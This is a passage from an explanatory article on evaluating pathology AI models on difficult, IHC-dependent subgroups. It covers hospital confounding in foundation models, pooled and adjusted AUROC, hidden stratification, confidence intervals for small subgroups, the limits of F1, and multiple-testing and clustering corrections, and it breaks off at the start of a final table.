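A subgroup can contain a larger share of slides from some laboratories than the full test set does, without anyone planning it. In the Blilie study, the Norwegian and French laboratories used IHC on about three times the share of slides that the Swiss laboratory did. In a test set with equal numbers of slides from each laboratory, the Norwegian and French laboratories would supply 67% of the slides but 86% of the IHC-dependent ones. A model that did badly on all types of slides from those two laboratories would then seem to have trouble with IHC-dependent cases.

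The type of specimen can also make subgroup results differ from overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested cancer detection in IHC-dependent cases on frozen sections. Comparing their result with one from ordinary needle biopsies would not separate the effect of diagnostic difficulty from the effect of freezing the tissue.

Foundation models can encode such differences even though they train on very large and varied collections of slides. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of these models with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer, from 34 medical centers. The centers differ in how they take biopsies, prepare and stain tissue, and scan slides. All 20 models retained some of this variation in their features, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces for each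 image.

The features predicted which hospital a slide came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study. For some models, images grouped first by hospital and only then into tumor and normal tissue. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

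Kömen and colleagues measure the problem with a robustness index. A model scores higher if images close to each other in its feature space share their biology more than their hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, cites scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models in an earlier version of the Kömen study. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust.

These hospital signatures cause specific errors. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), an earlier study of ten models, traced mistakes in classifying cancer types to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

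The same mechanism could distort results on difficult cases. If a referral hospital supplied mostly cancers to the training set, a model that learned to recognize the hospital might give higher scores to all slides from it, including benign mimics sent there for a second opinion. Sensitivity on the hospital's difficult cases would then look high and specificity low, regardless of what the model had learned about glands.

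Developers have made progress on this problem. Kömen and colleagues reduced the errors, but did not eliminate them, by standardizing the stain colors in the images or correcting the features for differences between hospitals. Further training the foundation models also seems to work well. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes another method that raised the index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores tended toward about 0.9.

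A model with a high index may still differ in accuracy between difficult and routine cases. Researchers need to compare its accuracy on the two within each hospital, and preferably on the same scanner and type of specimen. If a gap seen across all hospitals disappears within each one, the stain or scanner is a more likely explanation than difficulty.

### Why pooled AUROC can be higher or lower than every subgroup's

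When slides from different subgroups are pooled, the overall AUROC can be higher or lower than the AUROC in every subgroup. AUROC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative slide in which the model scores the positive slide higher, and pooling adds pairs whose two slides come from different subgroups.

Suppose a test set contains P cancer slides and N benign slides, making P × N pairs. Each pair combines a cancer slide from some subgroup *i* with a benign slide from some subgroup *j*, which may be the same subgroup. If those subgroups contain Pᵢ of the cancer slides and Nⱼ of the benign ones, they form Pᵢ × Nⱼ pairs. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of these pairs in which the cancer slide has the higher score. Adding up the correctly ranked pairs from every combination and dividing by the total gives:

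**Pooled AUROC = sum over all *i* and *j* of (Pᵢ / P) × (Nⱼ / N) × Aᵢⱼ**

Each combination of subgroups contributes its own AUROC to the overall AUROC, multiplied by the first subgroup's share of the cancers and the second's share of the benign slides. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove this for any number of groups in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. They developed it for credit and fraud models, but the arithmetic is the same for slides. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) use the same distinction between within-group and cross-group ranking to study clinical models.

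A model could have an AUROC of 0.70 on both difficult and routine slides, yet tend to give difficult slides higher scores whether or not they show cancer. Difficult cancers might then score higher than routine benign slides in 95% of pairs, while routine cancers score higher than difficult benign slides in only 30%. The pooled AUROC would therefore depend heavily on how the cancers are split between difficult and routine slides.

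| Cancer slide | Benign slide | AUROC for these pairs | Share of pairs if the difficult group has 80% of cancers and 20% of benign slides | Share of pairs if it has 20% of cancers and 80% of benign slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Difficult | 0.70 | 16% | 16% |
| Routine | Routine | 0.70 | 16% | 16% |
| Difficult | Routine | 0.95 | 64% | 4% |
| Routine | Difficult | 0.30 | 4% | 64% |
| **Pooled AUROC** | | | **0.844** | **0.454** |

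With the first mix, the pooled AUROC is (0.16 × 0.70) + (0.16 × 0.70) + (0.64 × 0.95) + (0.04 × 0.30) = 0.844, well above the model's AUROC of 0.70 within each group. Most of the cancers are difficult and most of the benign slides are routine, so the model can find most of the cancers just by telling difficult slides from routine ones.

With the second mix, the pooled value is 0.454, which is worse than chance, even though the model's ranking within each group hasn't changed. If each group has half the cancers and half the benign slides, the pooled value is about 0.66, still below both subgroup results.

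A pooled AUROC can also be high when the model does very poorly on one group. Sudjianto and Liu give a toy example with six cases in two groups. The model ranks the cases in one group perfectly and those in the other no better than chance, but the pooled AUROC is 0.889. They suggest also reporting the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Because each case is scored separately, the overall Brier score is a weighted average of the group scores.

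Pooled results are often inflated for models that predict molecular markers from tissue images. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that markers tend to occur together or alongside features such as tumor grade. A model can therefore appear to recognize a marker when it is partly recognizing a related marker or feature. Accuracy often dropped substantially when the researchers tested models within subgroups that shared the related feature, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions*. Pooling can inflate a diagnostic model's AUROC in the same way.

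### Comparing like with like

Unlike the ordinary AUROC, a covariate-adjusted AUROC compares each cancer slide only with benign slides from the same group. A covariate defines the groups and can be any recorded feature of a case, such as the hospital or whether the pathologist ordered IHC.

For separate groups, the adjusted AUROC is the average of the AUROCs within each group, weighted by each group's share of the cancers. In the example above, it is 0.70 with either mix. If the model instead scored 0.60 on a difficult group with 80% of the cancers and 0.90 on a routine group with the other 20%, the adjusted AUROC would be 0.66.

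Adjustment matters especially when researchers deliberately add difficult cases to a test set. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* covers a related design, in which researchers choose cases and controls from groups defined by a covariate. In simulations, the ordinary AUROC was biased when a marker was correlated with the covariate. Two equally good markers could appear different if one was more strongly correlated with it. The same could happen to two AI models on a test set with extra IHC-dependent slides if one model gave those slides unusually high scores.

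Researchers can also assess performance without dividing patients into fixed groups. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) describes an AUROC centered on one patient, which can give more weight to pairs that involve patients similar to that one. If every pair has the same weight, the result is the ordinary AUROC.

An adjusted AUROC is still an average, so a large group's result can hide a small group's. It also leaves out cross-group errors that may matter in practice. In the example, difficult benign slides usually outscore routine cancers, so a laboratory that used the model to decide which slides to read first would put many of them in the wrong order. An adjusted AUROC of 0.70 would not reveal this. Reporting the AUROC for each combination of groups shows errors both within and between groups.

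### An early example from thyroid surgery

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave an early example of how much the choice of cases can affect results in *Deep Learning-Based Recognition of Different Thyroid Cancer Categories Using Whole Frozen-Slide Images*. They trained a model on frozen sections from thyroid operations at a Chinese cancer hospital, using only slides of the two most common findings, papillary cancer and nodular goiter (a benign enlargement of the gland). The AUROC was 0.986 on 617 test slides of the same two kinds, but fell to 0.946 when the researchers added 147 slides with less common lesions.

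The errors were concentrated in one part of the added group:

| Lesion | Counted as | Test slides | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillary cancer | Positive | 283 | 13 | 5% |
| Nodular goiter | Negative | 334 | 9 | 3% |
| Adenomatous lesions and fibrous calcified nodules | Positive | 117 | 57 | 49% |
| Other benign lesions | Negative | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Other cancers | Positive | 5 | 0 | 0% |

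The 0.04 fall in AUROC understates how much worse the model did on pairs that included an added slide. The added slides brought the totals to 405 positives and 359 negatives, which form 145,395 positive-negative pairs. About 65% of those pairs involved only the original slides, which still had an AUROC of 0.986. For the pooled AUROC to be 0.946, the pairs with at least one less common lesion must have had an average AUROC of about 0.87.

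Apart from visual difficulty, the model may have done poorly on these lesions because they were not in its training data. The labels also contributed, because Zhu and colleagues counted the adenomatous lesions and calcified nodules as positive, although most were benign. A model that gave a benign one a low cancer score would be marked wrong, so the 49% error rate doesn't measure how often the model missed cancer.

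Case mix also affected the overall result. Zhu and colleagues intended the larger test set to resemble clinical practice, but they put all the less common lesions in it and used none for training. These lesions made up 19% of the test slides, compared with 11% of all the slides collected. Accuracy on this set was 89%. It would have been about 92% if less common lesions had made up 11% of the slides and the error rates for common and less common lesions had stayed the same.

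Su and colleagues cite the study to show how the makeup of a test set affects how reliable a model appears. The model scored 0.986 on the two findings it had trained on, but a pathologist who receives a frozen section during an operation doesn't know beforehand that it will show one of them.

### Hidden stratification

Zhu and colleagues could find the group on which the model did poorly because they knew what kind of lesion each slide showed. If the 764 test slides had been labeled only positive or negative, the labels would not have shown that these errors belonged to one group. Poor performance on a subclass that the labels don't identify is called hidden stratification.

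*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) argues that subgroup results can differ from overall accuracy because most medical datasets have incomplete labels. A label such as "cancer" covers many appearances, and a model may perform much worse on some than on others. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

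They describe three ways to look for such subsets. Experts can add the missing labels to the test set and score each subclass separately. They can also look for something the model's errors have in common, as Kludt and colleagues did with lung cancers. Finally, software can group the images by appearance, and researchers can check whether the model does badly on any group.

An IHC-dependent subgroup can itself contain smaller groups with different results. A good score on slides where the pathologist only wanted confirmation can hide a poor score on the ambiguous slides. Recording why the pathologist ordered the stain, as Chatrian and colleagues did, would reveal the difference.

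Other weaknesses are harder to find because nobody recorded the feature that causes them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have, and proposes a way to look for subgroups when the relevant feature wasn't recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping images by a model's own features can miss some weaknesses. Training tends to make a network's features less sensitive to variation that seems irrelevant to the task, so they may not separate images that differ in a subtle technical way, even if that difference makes the model less accurate.

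Software can also search recorded case features for combinations on which a model does unusually well or badly, as in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025). Searching many subgroups will turn up some that look bad by chance, so researchers need to test any weakness they find on new slides.

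## What can a subgroup AUROC or F1 score with a wide interval tell us?

A subgroup's score can also differ from the overall figure by chance. The same model would probably score somewhat higher or lower on a second set of 40 IHC-dependent slides from the same hospital. A 95% confidence interval indicates how large this variation is. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases entered the study, so wrong labels, a skewed choice of cases or a new scanner can still put the true value outside it.

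Many studies of medical imaging AI do not report confidence intervals. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large medical image computing conference, and found that only one gave confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) also examined the meeting's classification papers, and found that over half of the papers in the two groups combined gave no measure of uncertainty. Among the classification papers that gave one, 12% reported a confidence interval. A standard deviation was more common, but no classification paper calculated it on an independent test set. A standard deviation across rounds of training measures how much the training process varies, but a hospital that buys one finished model needs to know how well that model will perform on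 new patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval, as André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. When a study omits the interval, readers can sometimes calculate it from the raw counts, but McGenity and colleagues found that pathology AI papers often omitted the raw performance data or presented them ambiguously.

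### Why the smaller class limits precision

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which measures how much the AUROC would typically vary between samples of the same size. For an AUROC of A, measured on P cancer slides and N benign ones, it is:

**SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)}**

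Q₁ is the probability that two random cancer slides both score higher than one random benign slide. Q₂ is the probability that one random cancer slide scores higher than two random benign slides. Hanley and McNeil approximated both from the AUROC (A) alone, with Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

For an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and A² is 0.81. With 20 cancers and 20 benign slides, the top of the fraction is 0.09 + (19 × 0.0082) + (19 × 0.0426), or about 1.06. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.80 to 1.00. With 200 slides of each kind, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval is about 0.87 to 0.93.

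The table gives the result for other sample sizes, with the AUROC fixed at 0.90. The last column uses a logit transformation, which the next subsection explains.

| Cancer slides | Benign slides | Standard error | Simple interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
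| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

Adding 1,980 benign slides to the smallest set barely narrows the interval. The 2,020 slides form 40,000 cancer-benign pairs, but every pair uses one of the same 20 cancers. A single cancer with a very low score can rank below the benign slide in as many as 2,000 pairs. A set of 50 cancers and 50 benign slides gives a more precise AUROC than this set of 2,020.

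How much extra benign slides narrow the interval depends on the spread of the scores. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for Q₁ and Q₂ assumes that cancer scores vary more than benign ones, so having few cancers makes the interval especially wide. If both kinds of score followed bell curves of equal width, the extra 1,980 slides would narrow the interval from about ±0.10 to about ±0.07. Even then, the 100 evenly split slides would give a slightly narrower interval.

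The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many slides. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) calculated that, if the true AUROC is 0.90, a study needs 412 cases, half of them positive, for an 80% chance that the interval's lower limit is above 0.85. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, cite an older rule of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class.

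Few laboratories could quickly collect enough IHC-dependent slides to reach even the lower of those numbers. The Swiss laboratory in the Blilie study used IHC on 7% of its slides, and 40% of the IHC slides were benign. At those rates, it would need about 3,600 biopsy slides to find 100 benign ones that had needed IHC.

### Choosing an interval for AUROC

The simple interval is symmetric, so it fits poorly when the AUROC is high. If the true AUROC is 0.95, a study's estimate can be at most 0.05 too high but can be much further below the true value, so estimates from repeated studies have a longer tail toward 0.5. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, this skew grew as the true AUROC approached 1. In an example with an AUROC of 0.905 from 109 CT scans, the symmetric interval was 0.845 to 0.965, while an exact method that allowed for the skew gave 0.824 to 0.951.

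The logit transformation deals with this skew by stretching the scale near 1. The researcher converts the AUROC to ln(A / (1 − A)), calculates a symmetric interval there, and converts the limits back, so both always fall between 0 and 1. For 20 slides of each kind and an AUROC of 0.90, the interval shifts from 0.80–1.00 to 0.75–0.96.

Most software uses DeLong's method to calculate the standard error. For each cancer slide, it finds the share of benign slides with lower scores, and for each benign slide, the share of cancer slides with higher scores. It then divides the variance of each list by the number of slides in that list, adds the two results, and takes the square root. Unlike Hanley and McNeil's shortcut, this method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Researchers can use DeLong's standard error with the logit transformation, which determines the shape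 of the interval.

DeLong's method with the logit transformation works well in small samples. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated 10,000 studies for each of several sample sizes and counted how often each type of interval contained the true AUROC. With 20 cases in each class and a true AUROC of about 0.90, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time without the transformation and about 95% to 96% of the time with it. *Revisiting sample size planning* also found that, in studies of about 60 cases, intervals from DeLong's method with the logit transformation contained the true AUROC close to 95% of the time.

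Bootstrapping is another way to calculate the interval. Software draws slides at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates the AUROC for that set, repeats the process thousands of times, and in the percentile version takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method works for nearly any measure, including F1.

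André and colleagues compared versions of the bootstrap on 12 medical classification tasks, with 19 models per task. None of the tasks used tissue slides. The percentile version was the most reliable across settings, and the "basic" version, which reflects the percentile limits around the original estimate, was usually the worst. A third version, which corrects for bias and skew, did better than the percentile version for AUROC and F1 when samples were small.

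A bootstrap draws only from the slides in the sample, so six cancer slides can produce just 462 different resamples, however many thousands the software draws. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit risk, warns that bootstrap intervals for AUROC become less reliable when the smaller class has six or fewer cases. Some resamples can also miss a very small class entirely. If a subgroup has 20 slides and two are cancers, about 12% of ordinary resamples will contain no cancer and therefore have no AUROC. Resampling cancers and benign slides separately avoids that problem, but two cancers still provide too little information.

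*A comparison of confidence/credible interval methods* (2017) tested 29 methods and found that their intervals differed more as the AUROC rose and the sample shrank. The choice of method therefore matters most for small subgroups with a high AUROC, and a study should name the method it used.

When a paper gives only an AUROC, A, and the total number of cases, n, a reader can estimate a 95% confidence interval with the formula that Kottas and colleagues proposed: A ± 1.96 × √[A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1)]. The formula is suitable only when the classes are balanced. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time when one class had nine times as many cases as the other.

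### A perfect score on a few slides

Suppose a subgroup has five cancer slides and five benign slides, and a model scores every cancer slide higher than every benign one. The AUROC is 1.000, and a bootstrap interval runs from 1.000 to 1.000. Each resample draws from the same ten slides, repeating some and leaving others out, so every cancer slide in it still scores higher than every benign one. The interval would be the same with 500 slides of each kind if the model also separated them perfectly.

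When a subgroup's AUROC is 1, DeLong's method and Hanley and McNeil's formula both give a standard error of zero, so the confidence interval is a single point. A logit transformation doesn't fix this, because the logit of 1 is infinite. André and colleagues call such intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases the study didn't include.

With so few slides, an imperfect model can easily get a perfect AUROC. If the scores for cancerous and benign slides follow bell curves of equal width and the true AUROC is 0.90, the model will perfectly separate five cancerous slides from five benign ones about 30% of the time.

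When a model separates a sample perfectly, a researcher can still calculate a rough lower limit for its true AUROC. If the smaller class has *k* slides, the researcher can match each one with a different slide from the other class to make *k* pairs. A model with a true AUROC of A ranks all of these pairs correctly with probability Aᵏ, and perfect separation of the whole sample can't be more likely than that. The value of A that makes Aᵏ equal to 5% is a one-sided 95% lower limit. It is 0.55 for five slides in the smaller class, 0.86 for 20 and 0.97 for 100. The limit is cautious because it ignores all the other pairs, but it does depend on the number of slides.

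*A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* describes another workaround. One biomarker separated 26 patients from 41 controls perfectly, so the researchers replaced the highest control value with the lowest patient value. This lowered the AUROC to slightly below 1 and allowed them to calculate an interval.

### Zero missed cancers

Sensitivity has the same problem. If a model finds all 15 cancers in a subgroup, every resample will also show a sensitivity of 100%. An exact upper limit on the miss rate is the highest true rate at which finding all 15 would still be plausible. If the true miss rate is *m*, the model finds all *n* cancers with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* (the "rule of three") for all but small samples.

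| Cancers tested, none missed | Exact upper limit for the miss rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

The right denominator depends on the measure. Suppose the 15 cancers are part of a subgroup of 200 slides, and the model calls 40 slides positive, including all the cancers. The limit for sensitivity is based on the 15 cancers, so the model could still miss up to 18% of cancers. The limit for NPV is based on the 160 negative calls, so up to 1.9% of negative calls could be wrong. Dividing three by all 200 slides gives 1.5%, which isn't the limit for either measure. The same check applies to the prostate study in the next section, in which a model missed no cancers.

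### How much one case can change F1

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cancers the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cancers. If the model finds 8 of 10 cancers and has 2 false alarms, F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. Missing one more cancer would lower F1 to 14/19, or 0.74, and finding one more would raise it to 18/21, or 0.86.

An interval for F1 can be calculated with a bootstrap or from a simple proportion. The proportion excludes benign slides that the model classified correctly, because they don't affect F1. Of the 12 remaining slides, the model correctly identified cancer on 8. If J is this proportion, then F1 = 2J / (1 + J). The Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions from small samples, gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.86 for J, which converts to 0.56 to 0.93 for F1. With ten times as many slides of each kind, the interval for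 F1 would be 0.73 to 0.85.

With a narrow interval, a subgroup's F1 score would still depend on its case mix. F1 falls as cancer becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because PPV falls. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, PPV is 90% when half the slides are cancer but 50% when a tenth are. The next table compares a model with this sensitivity and specificity to a useless program that calls every slide cancer.

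| Share of slides with cancer | F1 at 90% sensitivity and specificity | F1 if every slide is called cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A good model could have an F1 of 0.64 in a subgroup with few cancers, and a useless model could have an F1 of 0.89 in a subgroup with many. Researchers can't compare F1 between subgroups unless they have about the same share of cancers. Comparing sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem.

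### Should studies report F1 at all?

The strongest criticism of F1 comes from the final version of the Van Calster paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Of the 32 measures it assesses, F1 is the only one that meets neither of two requirements. The first is that a measure should be "proper", which means that a model can't be expected to improve its score by giving wrong probabilities. The second is that a measure should either describe only statistical performance or fully account for the harm that different errors cause.

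The earlier version gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In 894 women, its estimates were too low on average. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated them to match the observed risk more closely, nearly all the summary measures based on a 10% threshold, including F1, became markedly worse. A researcher who used F1 to choose between the original and recalibrated models would have picked the original, which had less accurate probabilities.

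F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. In the invented test set from the first section, F1 is 0.72 with cancer as the positive class and 0.87 with benign tissue as the positive class, even though the model's calls are the same. Van Calster and colleagues also object that F1 is hard to interpret and that it ignores correct negative calls, which they consider a serious flaw in medicine, where sparing a healthy patient further tests has value.

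Researchers who favor F1 are usually thinking of rare diseases. When few slides are positive, accuracy and AUROC can both seem acceptable even though the model has a poor combination of sensitivity and PPV. Atiya and colleagues tested two HER2 models with moderate AUROCs. Both missed more than 90% of positive cancers at the default threshold, so neither could have had an F1 above about 0.18.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that how rare a disease is and how harmful it is to miss are separate matters, and that F1 measures neither. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of scores in each class, and a measure of clinical value such as net benefit, which weighs cancers found against false alarms. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions within an image, where there may be no clear way to count correct negatives.

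For an IHC-dependent subgroup, AUROC alone can't show whether the chosen threshold misses most cancers. Sensitivity and PPV should be reported separately, because a laboratory needs to know which of the two is low, and F1 combines them. Studies that report F1 should also give the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives so that readers can calculate the other measures.

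### Macro-averaging

A macro-average, such as the macro-AUC or macro-F1, gives every diagnostic class equal weight. In the invented test set, the two F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.87 have a macro-average of 0.80. Micro-averaging pools all the calls before calculating the measure, so common classes count for more.

Macro-averaging weights every class equally, so a common class can't hide poor results on a rare one, but noise in the rare class can shift the average substantially. Suppose a subgroup has 100 slides of each of two diagnoses and five of a third. One different call among the five changes that class's sensitivity by 20 percentage points and the macro-averaged sensitivity by almost 7. The same change in one of the large classes moves the macro-average by only a third of a point. The macro-average is therefore much less stable than the total of 205 slides suggests.

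André and colleagues found that intervals for macro-averages also need more data to be reliable. Intervals for accuracy, which is a micro-average, came close to their stated coverage with about 50 cases. Intervals for balanced accuracy, the macro-average of sensitivity across classes, needed about three times as many. The worst failures mostly occurred on test sets with very uneven class sizes. Readers of the macro-AUCs for BRAVE, the breast model covered later, therefore need the number of cases in each class as well as the intervals.

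### Comparing two subgroups

To find out whether a model does worse on IHC-dependent cases than on other cases, researchers should estimate the difference between the two scores and report it with its own interval. If the two subgroups contain different patients, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the subgroup scores.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.97 on 200 cancers and 200 benign slides that did not need IHC, and 0.90 on 20 cancers and 20 benign slides that did. The standard errors are 0.009 and 0.051, so the standard error of the difference is 0.052. The AUROC is 0.07 lower on the slides that needed IHC, with a 95% interval from 0.17 lower to 0.03 higher. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller subgroup, so doubling the size of the larger one would barely narrow the interval.

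Results on the cases that needed IHC should be compared with results on the cases that did not. Comparing them with results on the full test set understates the difference, because that set also contains the IHC-dependent slides. The overlap also breaks the assumption that the two groups are independent. That assumption fails too when two models are compared on the same slides, because a slide that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to allow for this correlation, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

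A common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 on both routine and IHC-dependent cases, and researchers test whether each score is above 0.85. With 200 positive and 200 negative slides in the routine subgroup, the interval is 0.87 to 0.93, so the result is significant. With only 20 of each in the IHC-dependent subgroup, the interval is 0.80 to 1.00, which includes 0.85, so the result is not significant. The researchers might then report that the model works on routine cases but not on IHC-dependent cases, even though its AUROC is the same on both.

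Checking whether two intervals overlap can also mislead. AUROCs of 0.90 ± 0.03 and 0.85 ± 0.03 have overlapping intervals, but their difference is 0.05 ± 0.04, which excludes zero.

### When no difference was found

A small study can miss a real difference. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test. With 200 positive and 200 negative cases in the routine group but only 20 of each in the IHC-dependent group, a two-sided test would detect that difference about 19% of the time.

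To show that two subgroups are equivalent, researchers first have to set a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They should choose it on clinical grounds before they see the results, because a margin chosen afterward can always be made wide enough to fit them. They can then claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided 5% tests, one against each end of the margin.

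Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.05 and the measured AUROC is exactly 0.90 in both groups. With 20 positive and 20 negative IHC-dependent slides, and 200 of each among routine slides, the 90% interval for the difference is about −0.09 to 0.09, so the study can't show equivalence despite the identical scores. It would need at least 77 positive and 77 negative IHC-dependent slides, and more for a good chance of success, because two measured scores rarely match this closely.

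If the only worry is that the model is worse on difficult cases, a non-inferiority test is enough, since it checks only that the model isn't worse by more than a chosen margin. A margin for sensitivity is often easier to justify than one for AUROC, because a pathologist can say how many extra missed cancers would be unacceptable.

### Testing many subgroups

A study that reports results by hospital, scanner, grade, age and IHC status can easily have 20 subgroups. If the model performs equally well in all of them and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

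Small subgroups also make the worst result look alarming. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of ten subgroups, and each subgroup contains 20 cancers. The chance that measured sensitivity will be 80% or lower in at least one subgroup is 76%. A paper that highlighted that subgroup would be reporting a difference caused by chance.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%, and the matching intervals are about 54% wider. A less strict correction, which André and colleagues used for the 3,078 tests in their study, limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Both corrections reduce precision, which is already low in small subgroups, so it is better to name one or two important subgroups in advance and treat the others as leads to check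 on new slides.

Partial pooling is another way to handle many small subgroups. It moves each subgroup's estimate toward the average, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest. In the simplest version, a subgroup's own result gets a weight of τ² / (τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across subgroups and SE is the standard error of that subgroup's estimate.

Suppose the average AUROC across several hospitals is 0.90 and τ is 0.05. If one hospital has an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.06, its own result gets a weight of 41%, and its adjusted estimate is 0.86. If the standard error were only 0.02, the weight would be 86% and the adjusted estimate 0.81. With the standard error of 0.06, adjustment also narrows the hospital's interval from 0.68–0.92 to about 0.78–0.93, if the average and τ are known.

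Moving each hospital's result toward the average makes sense when there is no reason beforehand to expect the AI to do worse at any one of them. But researchers single out IHC-dependent cases because they suspect the AI does worse on them, so moving that result toward the routine average could hide the weakness they are looking for. A safer statistical model would estimate a separate average for IHC-dependent cases and pool across hospitals within that group. Either way, a study should also report the unadjusted result.

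### Several slides from one patient

The formulas so far treat slides as independent, but one man's prostate biopsy can produce a dozen slides. These slides share anatomy, preparation and often a tumor, so a model that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify the others.

For a simple proportion such as sensitivity, the effective sample size is roughly the number of slides divided by 1 + (*s* − 1)ρ, where *s* is the number of slides per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With 12 slides from each of 10 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the 120 slides provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

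Ignoring the correlation between samples from the same subject can make an interval far too narrow. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated a blood test on 100 pigs with six samples from each. When samples from the same pig were clearly correlated, ordinary bootstrap intervals for AUROC contained the true value only 55% to 82% of the time. Intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole animals with all their samples, contained it about 94% of the time. In the most correlated setting, they were more than twice as wide as the ordinary intervals.

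Correcting for clustering doesn't always change the interval much. In the real data behind the simulation, which had 364 samples from 72 pigs, the ordinary interval was 0.936 to 0.978 and the cluster interval was 0.935 to 0.976. But researchers can't know how much the correction will matter until they try it, and Pang and colleagues found that the cluster method also worked when the correlation was close to zero.

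Drawing whole patients also helps when one man has slides in both subgroups, as happens when a pathologist orders IHC for one core out of 12. It doesn't make up for having very few patients. If the 15 cancer slides with no misses came from five men, and the model tended to get all of a man's slides right or all of them wrong, the upper limit for the miss rate would be closer to 45% than to 18%.

### Claims that a wide interval can support

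A small subgroup can show that a model performs badly more easily than it can show that a model performs well. If a model finds 8 of 20 cancers, the interval for sensitivity is 22% to 61%, which is wide but far below 95%. If it finds 18 of 20, the interval is 70% to 97%, so the model could be excellent or could miss 30% of cancers. The table applies this reasoning to the examples above, assuming independent slides and correct labels.

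| Result | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
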